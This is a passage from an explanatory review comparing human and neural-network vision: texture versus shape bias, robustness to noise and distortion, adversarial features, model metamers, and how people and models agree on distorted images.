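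Changing the architecture made less difference. A network that replaced every convolutional layer with attention, the operation transformers rely on, had a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching CNN. A network designed to resemble the primate visual system scored 20.3%. Convolution itself is therefore unlikely to cause the texture bias.

Networks that classified images by texture also contained information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze a trained ResNet-50 and fitted a simple classifier to the output of its last convolutional layers. This classifier identified the shape in 66.2% of cue-conflict images and the texture in 80.9%, where chance was 6.25%. For AlexNet, the figures were 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture. Both networks lost some of the shape information in later layers. The networks can therefore represent shape despite their texture bias, which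 training can weaken or reverse.

### A shape bias from a few dozen images

Small networks can learn to prefer shape very quickly if the training data favour it. Feinman and Lake (2018), in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks*, copied a method that psychologists use with toddlers. Each object had a shape, a colour and a texture, and its name depended only on its shape. They then showed the trained network a new object, and it had to pick which of three others had the same name. One matched the new object in shape, one in colour and one in texture.

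Feinman and Lake counted a network as having a shape bias once 70% of its choices were by shape, the level toddlers reached in an earlier study after weekly play sessions with four object names. A fully connected network with 30 hidden units, given the features as coded lists, needed only three examples in each of four categories to reach that level. A small CNN given colour images needed six examples in each of eight categories.

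The test used new objects, so these networks had learned something more general than a few names. *Changes in Visual Object Recognition Precede the Shape Bias in Early Noun Learning* describes a similar theory of child development. Children first learn what the members of particular categories have in common, and after enough categories they notice that things with the same name usually have the same shape. In Feinman and Lake's simulations, as in toddlers, the shape bias grew with vocabulary. The correlation across learners was 0.76 for the CNN and 0.81 for the toddlers.

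But colour and texture did not predict the names in this training, so using them would not have helped the networks. The experiment shows that a CNN can acquire a shape bias from little data, but not that it would favour shape over an equally predictive cue. It also does not settle where the human bias comes from. In *Perception of an object's global shape is best described by a model of skeletal structure in human infants* (2022), infants outperformed artificial networks at classifying objects by their overall shape, which suggests that people may not need long experience with objects to perceive shape well.

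### Why gradient descent favours colour and texture

Jarvers and Neumann (2024), in *Teaching deep networks to see shape*, tested what networks do when shape and another cue predict the category equally well. Each image showed a single object on a grey background. In one set, horizontal rectangles were red or blue and vertical ones green or magenta. In another, slanted stripes replaced the colours. Two more sets used the letters L and T in place of rectangles. The researchers made the colour rule fairly complicated so that no single colour channel would be enough to identify the category.

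Two large CNNs and two vision transformers, trained from random weights on these images, all learned the colour or the stripes. On grey objects, which differed only in shape, their accuracy was at or very near the 50% expected from guessing. When an object had the shape of one category and the colour or stripes of the other, they almost always classified it by the colour or stripes.

The CNNs could still learn shape when it was the only cue. Small CNNs trained only on grey objects were nearly perfect. VGG-19 reached 98.2% on rectangles and 84% on letters. ResNet-50 reached only 75.5% on rectangles and failed to learn the letters, so shape was also a harder cue for this network to learn.

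Hermann and colleagues had earlier trained CNNs on cue-conflict images with labels that followed either the shape or the texture, and the networks learned shape about as easily as texture. They concluded that the texture bias comes from ImageNet rather than from the inductive biases of CNNs. However, only one cue predicted the labels in each of their runs, whereas Jarvers and Neumann let the cues compete. Even if a network can learn one cue well in isolation, it may rely on another that it learns sooner when both are available.

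They attribute this to gradient descent averaging the weight changes from many images. If four training images show red horizontal rectangles, each produces much the same change in a filter for red, say +1, so the average is +1. The change in an edge filter depends on whether the rectangle is lighter or darker than its background. If two images produce +1 and two produce −1, the average is 0, and this batch leaves the edge filter unchanged.

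To check whether this happens in a real network, Jarvers and Neumann calculated how similar the weight changes were for every pair of images. The table of these similarities is called the neural tangent kernel. They grouped the images with the most similar changes. In a CNN that had learned colour, these groups closely matched the categories. The match was weaker, but still clear, in one that had learned stripes. There was little match in one that had learned shape, so the changes that help with shape are more likely to cancel out.

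Results from a modified CNN, in which nearby positions in a feature map compete, support this account. The competition suppresses activity in uniform areas, so fewer units are active for each image and the weight changes for different images overlap less. After training on coloured rectangles, the network classified 86.5% of grey ones correctly and 68.6% of the conflict images by shape. It learned less about shape from the other sets, and its ordinary accuracy on striped letters was 96.1%, against the plain CNN's 100%. Jarvers and Neumann think that competition helped mainly by making colour and texture harder to learn.

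Nothing in the training data favoured colour over shape, so part of the texture bias is an inductive bias and not learned from the data, at least in these images. Jarvers and Neumann acknowledge that training on photographs may work differently, because natural shapes and textures are far more varied and neither predicts the category perfectly.

### Removing one cue at a time

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the original claim about photographs. They raise two objections to the cue-conflict images and one to the way people answered. First, the textures contain pieces of shape; the "bottle" texture, for instance, is a picture of many bottles. Second, style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so there is more of it in the image. Third, people answered by clicking on icons that show outlines,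 which may have steered them towards shape.

A network's choice between two conflicting cues may also reveal little about how much it needs either one in a normal photograph. Burgert and colleagues therefore weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained:

relative accuracy = accuracy on altered images / accuracy on the originals.

The researchers used 800 ImageNet photographs from the same 16 categories and tested 20 people, who now chose from written category names. They cut each photograph into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt its overall shape. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shapes such as an ear or a wheel. A smoothing filter reduced texture while keeping most edges, and conversion to greyscale removed colour.

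| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2 (a recent CNN) | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| ViT (vision transformer) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
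| Swin (vision transformer) | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP (trained on pictures and captions) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The ResNet-50 with basic training lost far more accuracy when local shape was disrupted than when texture was reduced. Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs have no inherent texture bias and rely mostly on local shape.

Their own measurements weaken this comparison. By their measures of edges and fine detail, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape in an image, while a smoothing filter nearly identical to the one in the experiment left about 52% of the texture. The networks may have coped better with smoothing because half of the texture remained. Shuffling also creates artificial edges between the pieces. But when the researchers suppressed two cues together, networks did better with only shape left than with only texture left, which supports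 their conclusion.

The two studies agree more than their titles suggest. ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy when texture was reduced, while people lost 2%, so this network still depends on texture more than people do. Both studies also found that training can greatly change which features a network relies on. Modern training raised relative accuracy under the 6 by 6 shuffle from 27.6% to 61.8% with the same architecture. ResNet-50s trained on satellite and aerial images depended more on texture, and those trained on medical images depended more on colour.

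These percentages allow a comparison between recent types of network, but they are not shape-bias scores and can't be compared with the 95.9% for people in the earlier test. The basic vision transformer resembled the well-trained CNNs, so attention alone does not make a network use cues as people do. CLIP came closest to people on every measure except colour, where one CNN (EfficientNet, at 98.7%) was slightly closer. Training on captions may lead a network to represent what an object is instead of how its surface looks, but CLIP also differs from the CNNs in size and training images, and the experiment does not separate these effects.

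### Using shape without seeing it as people do

A network can choose the category that matches an object's shape and still represent that shape differently from how a person does. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) gave networks pictures of objects with the wrong surface texture. The networks recognised some, mostly man-made things, but shape had almost no influence on their answers for animals. Baker and colleagues concluded that the networks respond to some local features of shape but not to an object's overall shape.

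People are particularly sensitive to how the parts of an object fit together. A mug and a bucket both consist of a cylinder and a curved handle, but they differ in where the handle is attached. People may be sensitive to such relations because they are a good guide to an object's category, in which case any learner would discover them by learning to classify objects. Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *Human shape representations are not an emergent property of learning to classify objects* by examining the internal representations of CNNs trained on large sets of objects. The CNNs did not show the human sensitivity to changes in these relations.

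This weakens the case for treating a high shape-bias score as evidence of human-like vision. Jarvers and Neumann note that networks trained on repainted photographs still seem unable to process overall shape. They also suggest why earlier studies reported a higher shape bias in vision transformers than in CNNs. Attention combines similar patches from different parts of an image, so a transformer may find enough matching local detail to recognise an object even after style transfer has changed its texture. In their experiments, transformers trained from random weights could not learn to classify the grey objects, though transformers pretrained on ImageNet could.

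*Feature blindness* suggests that people may have a shape bias because of limits on their vision and memory, while CNNs may acquire one from the statistics of their training images. If so, similar scores on one test are weak evidence that people and networks will agree on another.

Training networks on something other than categories may make them more like people. Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, report that networks trained on sequences of views of a scene and information about the viewer's movement match human accuracy in tests of three-dimensional shape perception. Equal accuracy doesn't prove that the networks and people use the same representations, but it makes it less likely that the failures of networks trained to sort photographs are failures of neural networks in general.

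### The direction of mistakes

Two observers with the same accuracy can make different mistakes, which may reveal what each relies on when an image is unclear. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) compared how people and networks confuse 16 categories in distorted photographs. They checked whether observers confused each pair of categories at the same rate in both directions. If an observer labels 12% of dogs as cats but 4% of cats as dogs, the difference for that pair is 0.08.

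Sixteen categories form 120 pairs. For each pair, Caglar and colleagues compared how often each category was mistaken for the other. The two directions differed in 71.2% of pairs for people, by an average of 0.042, and in 53.5% of pairs for the networks, by an average of 0.141. People's mistakes thus slightly favoured one direction in many pairs, while networks put many images into a few wrong categories. The most common wrong categories also changed more between kinds of distortion in networks than in people.

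The first measure is sensitive to error because a single stray answer is enough to make a pair count as unequal. Careless clicks could therefore raise the human figure and, by adding many tiny differences, lower the average size of the differences. The gap in average size between people and networks is more convincing. Each person's average was between 0.024 and 0.043, well below the range of 0.121 to 0.154 for ordinary CNNs and some of the networks trained on distorted images.

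The difference persists in newer networks. Caglar and colleagues tested 15 modern systems, including vision transformers and CLIP, and every type had fewer unequal pairs and larger differences than people. This was true even of the systems that an existing benchmark ranks as most human-like because they tend to misclassify the same images as people. CLIP therefore resembles people closely when Burgert and colleagues remove a cue, but not in the direction of its mistakes.

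For networks trained on particular distortions or mixtures of noise, the average differences fell to 0.030 and 0.025, below the human level, but only 50.3% and 58.3% of pairs were unequal. These networks fall in the human range on a measure that combines the number and size of the differences, although they don't match people on either one separately.

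## Noise, distortion and the robustness of vision systems

A network that memorises noise images can only use the speckle. To recognise a car in a photograph covered with the same speckle, it has to ignore the speckle. People do badly at the first task and well at the second, and ordinary CNNs do the opposite. One missing human bias may not explain both differences, because the networks with internal noise lost the ability to memorise noise images but improved little on distorted photographs.

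Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) suggested in *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* how the two tasks might still be connected. As they added more noise to photographs, CNNs increasingly assigned the images to the same few categories. The networks may treat the noise as part of the object and its texture, while people see it as a layer in front of the picture. Both interpretations are consistent with the pixels, so preferring one is an inductive bias.

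### Training on one kind of distortion

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, compared how well people and CNNs recognise altered photographs, in 82,880 trials. They altered the photographs in twelve ways, from removing the colour to heavy blurring. People saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, followed by a noise pattern that limited further processing in the brain, and then chose one of 16 categories. Three CNNs trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs handled colour changes about as well as people did. People did better on all the other alterations, and the gap was especially wide for noise, blur and rotation. Under strong noise, one network classified almost every image as a bottle.

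The researchers then trained versions of ResNet-50 from random weights, each on a single kind of distortion. These networks beat people by a large margin on the distortion they were trained on, but the improvement rarely carried over to others. In the most striking case, a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed close to chance on uniform noise, and vice versa. Uniform noise shifts the brightness of every pixel by a random amount from a fixed range.

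Training on a wider variety of images did not help. Two further networks were each trained on eight kinds of image, one without uniform noise and the other without salt-and-pepper noise. Both did well on the kinds they had trained on but scored only 11% to 14% on the missing one, where chance was 6.25% and a network trained specifically on that noise scored above 70%. The two kinds of noise look much alike to people, and Geirhos and colleagues expect people to do about equally well on both, but they measured human accuracy only for uniform noise.

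The two kinds of noise may call for different remedies. Suppose nine neighbouring pixels should all have a brightness of 0.6. Salt-and-pepper noise might change them to

0.6, 0.6, 0, 0.6, 1, 0.6, 0.6, 0, 0.6.

A network can learn to handle salt-and-pepper noise by discarding every 0 and 1, which leaves exactly the right value. Discarding extremes doesn't help with uniform noise, which shifts all nine values a little, so the network has to average them. Averaging should help somewhat with salt-and-pepper noise, since it gives 0.51 for these nine pixels, but Geirhos and colleagues found almost no transfer in either direction. They did not test which rules the networks had learned.

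The specialists didn't need a human-like bias to succeed, because their training images contained the same kind of noise they had to ignore in testing. Their failure on the other kind of noise is better evidence that they lack something people have. The training images don't determine how to treat a new distortion, yet people cope with many distortions they have never met in that exact form. The experiment doesn't show whether people owe this ability to a lifetime of rain, dirt and poor light or to the way the brain is built.

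### Noise training and human thresholds

Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, mixed photographs and noise in known proportions:

image = w × photograph + (1 − w) × noise.

The noise was either independent at every pixel or had the balance of frequencies found in photographs, which makes it look like clouds. The researchers tested 20 people and eight CNNs on 16 categories and calculated a threshold for each person and network, defined as the value of w at which they got half the answers right. A lower threshold means better recognition.

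| | Independent noise | Cloud-like noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Ordinary CNNs | 0.535 | 0.446 |

People could recognise an object when the photograph made up only about a quarter of the mixture, while the networks needed around half. People also had more trouble with cloud-like noise than with independent noise, while the networks showed the opposite pattern. One would expect any system that combines neighbouring pixels to show the human pattern. Averaging a 3 by 3 block cuts independent noise to a third of its strength, but hardly reduces cloud-like noise, because that noise shifts neighbouring pixels in the same direction. Jang and colleagues infer that ordinary CNNs fail to pool information over large enough areas when the noise is independent.

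The researchers then trained one of the eight networks, VGG-19, further on a mixture of clean photographs and photographs with both kinds of noise. After this training, it outperformed all 20 people on both kinds. Like people, it did worse on the cloud-like noise.

Another experiment compared people and networks on 800 individual photographs. Each photograph emerged slowly from independent noise until the viewer stopped it and named the object. Some objects were recognisable much earlier than others, and the noise-trained network's recognition thresholds had a correlation of 0.53 with people's, which corresponds to about 28% of the variation between photographs. For a network given the same amount of extra training on clean photographs, the correlation was 0.24, or about 6% of the variation. The correlation between two halves of the human group was 0.94. In brain scans of eight people, the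 noise-trained network's middle and later layers also matched activity in the visual cortex better than the ordinary network's did.

The clean-photograph control shows that the noise caused the improvement. Noise training made the network both more robust and more human-like, but the control does not show that the network became robust because it became more human-like. Pooling over larger areas could have caused both changes.

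### From artificial noise to bad weather

Training with noise also improved the networks' performance on some images unlike those they were trained on. Jang and colleagues collected 102 photographs of vehicles in rain, snow, fog and similar conditions, and 102 clear ones. A version of VGG-19 trained with noise on all 1,000 ImageNet categories did as well as the ordinary network on the clear photographs and better on the others. The difference was reliable for photographs whose visual noise people had rated as moderate or strong.

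Networks trained on independent Gaussian noise also did better than ordinary ones on salt-and-pepper noise. This seems to contradict the 2018 result, but the studies differ. Jang and colleagues started from a network that could already recognise ImageNet photographs, whereas the earlier networks started from random weights and were trained on about a fifth as many photographs. Jang and colleagues also compared their network only with an ordinary one, while the 2018 study also compared its networks with specialists, a harder standard. Transfer between types of noise was inconsistent in both studies. Training on independent or cloud-like noise alone did not make a network robust to the other.

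In *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, a commentary on the study, Thompson (2021) points out that two kinds of noise are too few to show how well such training generalises. Thompson accepts that exposure to varied conditions may help with new conditions that have similar statistics, but thinks people probably have further inductive biases that current networks and training methods lack. Jang and colleagues lean towards experience, suggesting that people's robustness to noise comes partly from earlier training. They cite evidence that children get much better at recognising objects in noise between the ages of three and five.

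### Front ends modelled on the visual cortex

Some researchers have tried to make networks more robust by modelling the first stage on the early visual system. Malhotra and colleagues put fixed edge detectors into VGG16, which protected it against stray pixels but reduced its ordinary accuracy somewhat. The detectors should help much less against disturbances that pass through the filters, such as cloud-like noise. Tsvetkov and colleagues tried a narrow first layer, which slightly improved performance on distorted photographs in combination with other changes.

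The noise-trained VGG-19 suggests that a better front end isn't necessary either. It became more robust to noise than any of the people tested, though the filters in its first layer hardly changed. For each layer, Jang and colleagues compared the network's activity for a clean photograph with its activity for the same photograph in noise. In the first few layers, noise disturbed the noise-trained network about as much as the ordinary one. The two diverged from the fourth layer on, with the effect of independent noise growing from layer to layer in the ordinary network and shrinking in the noise-trained one.

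### Photographs that look mislabelled

Adversarial images, unlike images with random noise, are designed to disturb a network, using changes too small for people to notice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) tested whether these changes contain real information about the categories or only exploit quirks of the network that have nothing to do with real objects.

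1. Take a training photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another category, such as "cat".
2. Change the pixels very slightly until an ordinary network classifies the photograph as a cat.
3. Label the changed photograph "cat" and put it in a new training set.
4. Train a new network on this set, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

A person looking through the new training set would think every image was mislabeled. In one version, the experimenters chose each new label at random. In the other, they used a fixed rule, so that every dog might be labeled "cat" and every cat "deer".

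| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, reduced ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most surprising. The new network classified 43.7% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, where chance is 10%. Its training labels followed a fixed rule, so the visible animal predicted them perfectly. A network that learned "looks like a dog, so answer cat" would fit the whole training set but get every real dog wrong. The new network must have relied heavily on the faint patterns, which must also occur in real photographs of cats.

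Ilyas and colleagues define such patterns for the case of two categories, labelled +1 and −1. They call a feature useful if the average of label × feature is above zero, and robust if the average stays above zero even after the most damaging small change to every image. A feature with an average of 0.8 is robust if small changes can lower it by only 0.3, to 0.5. Another feature has an average of 0.6, but small changes can lower it by 1, to −0.4. It is useful but not robust, because it helps with ordinary photographs but points to the wrong category in adversarial ones. Standard training rewards a network for using both kinds of feature.

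People's inability to see a pattern in images is not enough to show that a network has merely memorised them. The changes in this experiment look meaningless to people, but a network that learns them can classify new photographs. A network that fits independent random pixels, however, has only memorised them.

In the reverse experiment, the researchers took a network that adversarial training had made robust and altered unrelated photographs until they produced the same activity in its second-to-last layer as the original training photographs. A new network trained on these images by ordinary methods was accurate on real photographs and fairly resistant to adversarial changes. When the researchers used an ordinary network to make the images instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no resistance.

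The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues comes closest, among those on robustness, to showing that using more human-like features makes a network more robust. They removed patterns that people can't see from the training data and kept the training method the same, and the network became more robust. This changed the data and not the inductive bias, but a network built to ignore the same patterns should benefit in the same way. They conclude that robust networks whose decisions people can understand will need human preferences built into their training. However, they measured resistance to small deliberate changes, which is different from coping with fog or heavy noise.

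In the version with random labels, however, a small part of the accuracy may come from visible features that leaked into the changes. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial images contain no useful patterns. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and argues that the theory of non-robust features does not cover them.

### Images that a network treats as the same

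A network also ignores differences that are obvious to people. If a layer passes on only the sum of two pixels, the pairs (3, 1) and (0, 4) produce the same output, and no later layer can distinguish them. Psychologists use the term "metamers" for physically different stimuli that an observer cannot tell apart. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) produced metamers for artificial networks.

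They recorded the activity that a photograph caused at one stage of a network. Then, keeping the network's weights fixed, they used gradient descent to change the pixels of a random noise image until it caused nearly the same activity at that stage. They accepted the new image only if its activity matched the photograph's far more closely than the activity from two randomly chosen images would match, and if the network put it in the same category as the photograph. If the network is insensitive to the same differences as people, people should be able to tell from the new image what the photograph showed.

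People could often recognise images generated to match a network's activity at an early stage. For the latest stages of the first five networks tested, people were near chance in choosing among 16 categories, and many of the images looked like noise to them. Five networks trained on larger datasets gave the same result, as did networks trained without labels. The noise each image started from is presumably still visible wherever it doesn't affect the network's activity, but people did poorly whichever optimisation procedure the researchers used.

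A network can classify a photograph of a cat correctly and still respond in the same way, in its later layers, to something that no person would call a cat. Neither ordinary recognition nor the memorisation of noise images rules this out.

Feather and colleagues found that when people failed to recognise a network's metamers, other networks tended to fail too. Much of the discrepancy between people and a network therefore comes from quirks of that particular network, rather than from a bias that all people have and all networks lack.

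Some changes to training or architecture made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but no network's metamers were nearly as recognisable as natural images. Networks with more recognisable metamers were not reliably more resistant to adversarial images, which counts against treating human-likeness on this test and robustness as one property. *MAME* (2026) has since added human feedback to the search for metamers.

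### Large models and new distortions

In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) tested 90 people on 17 sets of unusual images, in 85,120 trials, and compared them with 52 networks (by Wichmann and Geirhos's count), some of which had trained on as many as a billion images. People had previously done better than networks on distorted photographs, but the best networks now did better than people on most of the sets. These networks made mistakes on different images than people did.

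A billion pictures from the web are likely to include noisy, blurred and badly compressed ones, so these networks may have been trained on the test distortions. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) found web pictures that resemble those in ImageNet-C, the standard collection of distorted photographs. They therefore invented six distortions that should be rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph from small tiles cut from other photographs, another pastes picture fragments over it, and a third makes the squares of a grid alternately lighter and darker. Nineteen people and 58 networks sorted the distorted photographs into 16 categories. The table gives the average over all six distortions and five strengths.

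| Observer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| EVA-G (very large vision transformer) | 67.5% |
| ViT-H (large vision transformer, web pictures and captions) | 57.3% |
| Best human score on each distortion | 55.2% |
| ConvNeXt-XXL (large CNN, web pictures and captions) | 54.8% |
| GPT-4o (general-purpose model) | 54.1% |
| ViT-B (smaller transformer, enlarged ImageNet) | 47.1% |
| Average person | 47.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B (smaller CNN, web pictures and captions) | 42.3% |
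| ViT-B (smaller transformer, web pictures and captions) | 36.4% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 19.9% |

The best networks were more accurate than people on distortions that the networks had probably never seen. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so current systems can score at least this high.

Size appears to matter a great deal. The large transformer trained on web pictures scored about 21 points more than the small one, and the large CNN scored 12.5 points more than its smaller relative. Training on web pictures was not enough by itself, since the small transformer trained on them did worse than one trained on an enlarged ImageNet. Convolutional networks can also do well, as the large CNN came within three points of the comparable transformer and scored far above ResNet-50. These comparisons are rough because the networks also differ in details such as image patch size, and Li and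 colleagues did not vary one factor at a time.

The networks' lead was greatest where people had to see past an obstruction or uneven lighting. On the grid of light and dark squares, the best network in the table of results scored 98.6% and the best person 63.4%. On the pictures rebuilt from tiles, the best person scored slightly higher, with 58.0% against the best network's 53.6%. Some networks still gave the right answer when the stickers were at their highest strength and covered about 92% of the object. Li and colleagues suspect that these networks used what was left of the background. If so, a human-like tendency to look for the object itself would have made the task harder.

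The mistakes also suggest that a human-like bias did not cause these gains. Li and colleagues counted how often a network and a person were both right or both wrong about the same image, and corrected this for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If a person is right half the time and a network 60% of the time, they will agree on 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 65%, κ is (0.65 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.3. No network scored above about 0.45, which is in line with results for much older networks, even though accuracy had risen greatly since then.

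The large transformer's average accuracy on the new distortions was about 57% without training on them and 88% with it. Li and colleagues think the gain came partly from cues people don't use. Specialist models trained this way had already scored better than people in 2018.

### Mild and severe distortion

A value of κ means little without knowing how well people agree with one another, and this depends on how hard the images are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, used the human data from the 2021 study to put different distortions on a common scale. They converted each accuracy p to ln(p / (1 − p)) and calculated

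score = (average for distorted images − average for clean images) / standard deviation for clean images.

For example, if the averages are 2.94 and 0.85 on the converted scale, which correspond to accuracies of 95% and 70%, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the score is about −4.2. A given amount of blur and a given loss of contrast count as equally severe if they get the same score, however different they look. Xu and colleagues left out the images on which people could only guess, because two observers who are both guessing will seem to disagree whatever their biases.

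When images were mildly distorted, CNNs made more human-like mistakes than vision transformers did. When the distortion was severe, vision transformers made the more human-like mistakes, and under heavy blur or noise the CNNs' mistakes had almost nothing in common with people's. Models trained on pictures and captions did well in both cases. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the CNNs' results on mild distortions. Shape and texture usually indicate the same category while both are still visible, so a network that relies on texture may give human-like answers for the wrong reason. Alternatively, people may rely more on texture when a picture is slightly degraded.

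The transformers were often more accurate on clear and lightly altered pictures, but their mistakes on mildly distorted ones were the least human-like. It is again uncertain whether the language itself helped the models trained with captions. No model agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with one another.
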